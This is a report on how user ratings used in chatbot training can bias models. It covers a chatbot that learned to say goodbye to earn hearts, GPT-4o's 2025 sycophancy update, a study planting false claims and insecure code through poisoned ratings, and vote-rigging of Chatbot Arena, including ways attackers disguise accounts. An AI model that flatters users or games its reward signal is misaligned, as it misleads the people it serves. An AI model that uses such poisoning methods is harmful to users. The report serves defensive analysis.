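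They tested two versions against a baseline, with at least a million prompts for each. A weight of 0.1 on the Love score raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised the rate of Love reactions by 28% and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

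At a baseline of 0.1%, a 28% increase in Love reactions means 28 more per 100,000 responses. About 2,080 more of those responses contained "bye", or 74 for every extra Love reaction. The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. But those reactions were an incomplete measure of a good answer.

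Users seldom leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model penalised some correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only slightly. Instead, they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. To address the goodbyes, they suggest that future training could count the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high.

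### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

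OpenAI trained the update on several reward signals and tested it before release, whereas Cursor's loop feeds new user reactions back to the model within hours. The episode is therefore evidence about biased ratings rather than the speed of online learning. With a faster loop, people would have had less time to notice a similar bias before the next update.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in A/B tests liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test that could block the release measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

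The A/B tests were not an independent check, because they relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But long-term use can also favor sycophancy. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the version won its A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team in charge of the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. In OpenAI's own account, the warning was less explicit.

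Checks on single ratings miss a bias toward flattery. Suppose 70% of users approve of an accurate answer and 80% approve of a flattering one. Every rating is genuine and within the permitted range. With a million ratings for each answer, the standard error of each approval rate is below 0.05 percentage points, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. A filter that removed ratings disagreeing with the majority would delete the complaints from the 20% of users who disapprove of the flattering answer.

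### Planting false claims through votes

A dishonest user can exploit the same channel. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like any user, can only send prompts and rate the answers. The attacker gives positive ratings to answers that contain a chosen false claim. The researchers simulated these ratings, mixed them with ordinary preference data, and trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on the mixture.

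In the main tests, the researchers poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples, then asked the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer. For claims about an imaginary animal, the share of false choices rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a release test that measured only general ability would have missed the attack.

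Adding honest data did little to protect the model. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, and that ratings of answers on other subjects do not counteract this shift. A contamination rate of about 1% is therefore a poor measure of the risk, since nearly all the ratings that mention the planted claim may be false.

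The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The false news and the imaginary animal seldom appeared at the usual amounts of poisoning. In an early test, even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false content in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. After training on the usual 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding problems. This may be because the model could already produce the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely.

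The effect was smaller with DPO, another common training method, at about 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers trained only open-weight models on the poisoned ratings, and they did not test a live system or any filter. Their experiments show that votes can change what a model says as well as its style, but they do not show how often such an attack would succeed against a company that screens its feedback.

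### Limits on accounts

The best measurements of defences against dishonest voters come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes determine a ranking of the models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates the cost of manipulating it as

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of identifying the models

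where N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number each account may take. The brackets mean rounding up. Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account and would pay about $440, mostly to build a classifier that recognises which model wrote an answer. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and a rate limit means that the attacker needs more of them.

Such limits help less when an attack needs few votes. The false news experiment used 100 poisoned ratings, which would need only ten accounts at ten votes per account. Chatbot operators therefore need to examine what accounts vote for as well as how often they vote.

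The same paper proposes comparing each account's votes with those of ordinary users, and flagging the account if an ordinary user would produce such an unusual pattern less than 1% of the time. This threshold wrongly flags about 1% of honest accounts, or 10,000 in a million, so most flags could be false if attackers are rare. In simulations, the test detected attackers who voted at random between models they did not care about, but failed to detect those who followed the public ranking in these votes. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers but made the ranking less accurate.

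*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) compares checks on accounts with checks on individual votes. Suspending accounts that gave the same kind of vote in 100 consecutive comparisons removed 80% of the benefit of a simple attack. The filter on individual votes deleted those that were unlikely given the models' records. The two strongest attacks still raised a model by six or seven places with the filter at its strictest setting, and by nine or ten at its loosest.

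Attackers can also disguise their accounts by making some votes look normal. When about 20% of the votes in one of these attacks looked normal, the account test's detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. These simulations measured changes to a ranking, not to a trained model. An attacker who spreads votes over many accounts would also leave little history to test. Limits on accounts don't prevent flattery, because the users who reward it behave normally.

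### Provenance and tests before release

Provenance is a record of the account, time and prompt behind each rating, and of the model version that wrote the answer. With it, an operator can count how many established accounts support a change, or give less weight to ratings when the prompt supplied the claim. A hundred positive ratings for the same unusual claim, all from new accounts, would justify a closer look, but real news can produce the same pattern, so someone has to check the claim. Hillel and colleagues call for auditing user feedback but do not test a defence of this kind.

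The operator also needs the record to repair the model, because deleting false ratings does not undo the updates they have already caused. If the model is updated every five hours, an attack that goes unnoticed for a week can influence more than 30 versions. Repair would mean returning to a version from before the attack and retraining it without the false ratings, which is possible only if the operator has kept both that version and the record.

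Pre-release tests can catch a harmful change whether it came from attackers, honest users or a faulty reward formula, provided they measure the right behaviour. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give expert testers more weight and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when A/B results look good. Cursor monitors its models for new habits during simulated training as well. It noticed Composer 2 starting to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal instead of its other tools. It sometimes adds rewards to correct such habits. Neither company reports how many harmful changes its tests catch or how many good updates they delay.

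A test can also share the fault it is meant to detect. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that Cursor still collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and now uses models derived from its newest one as reward models and judges for later training. If users have taught the newest model a bad habit, those judges may score the same habit highly in the next model. ZenML notes that the talk did not explain how Cursor checks for errors passed on in this way. Tasks with known correct answers, and reviewers who have not seen the users' ratings, would provide a more independent test.
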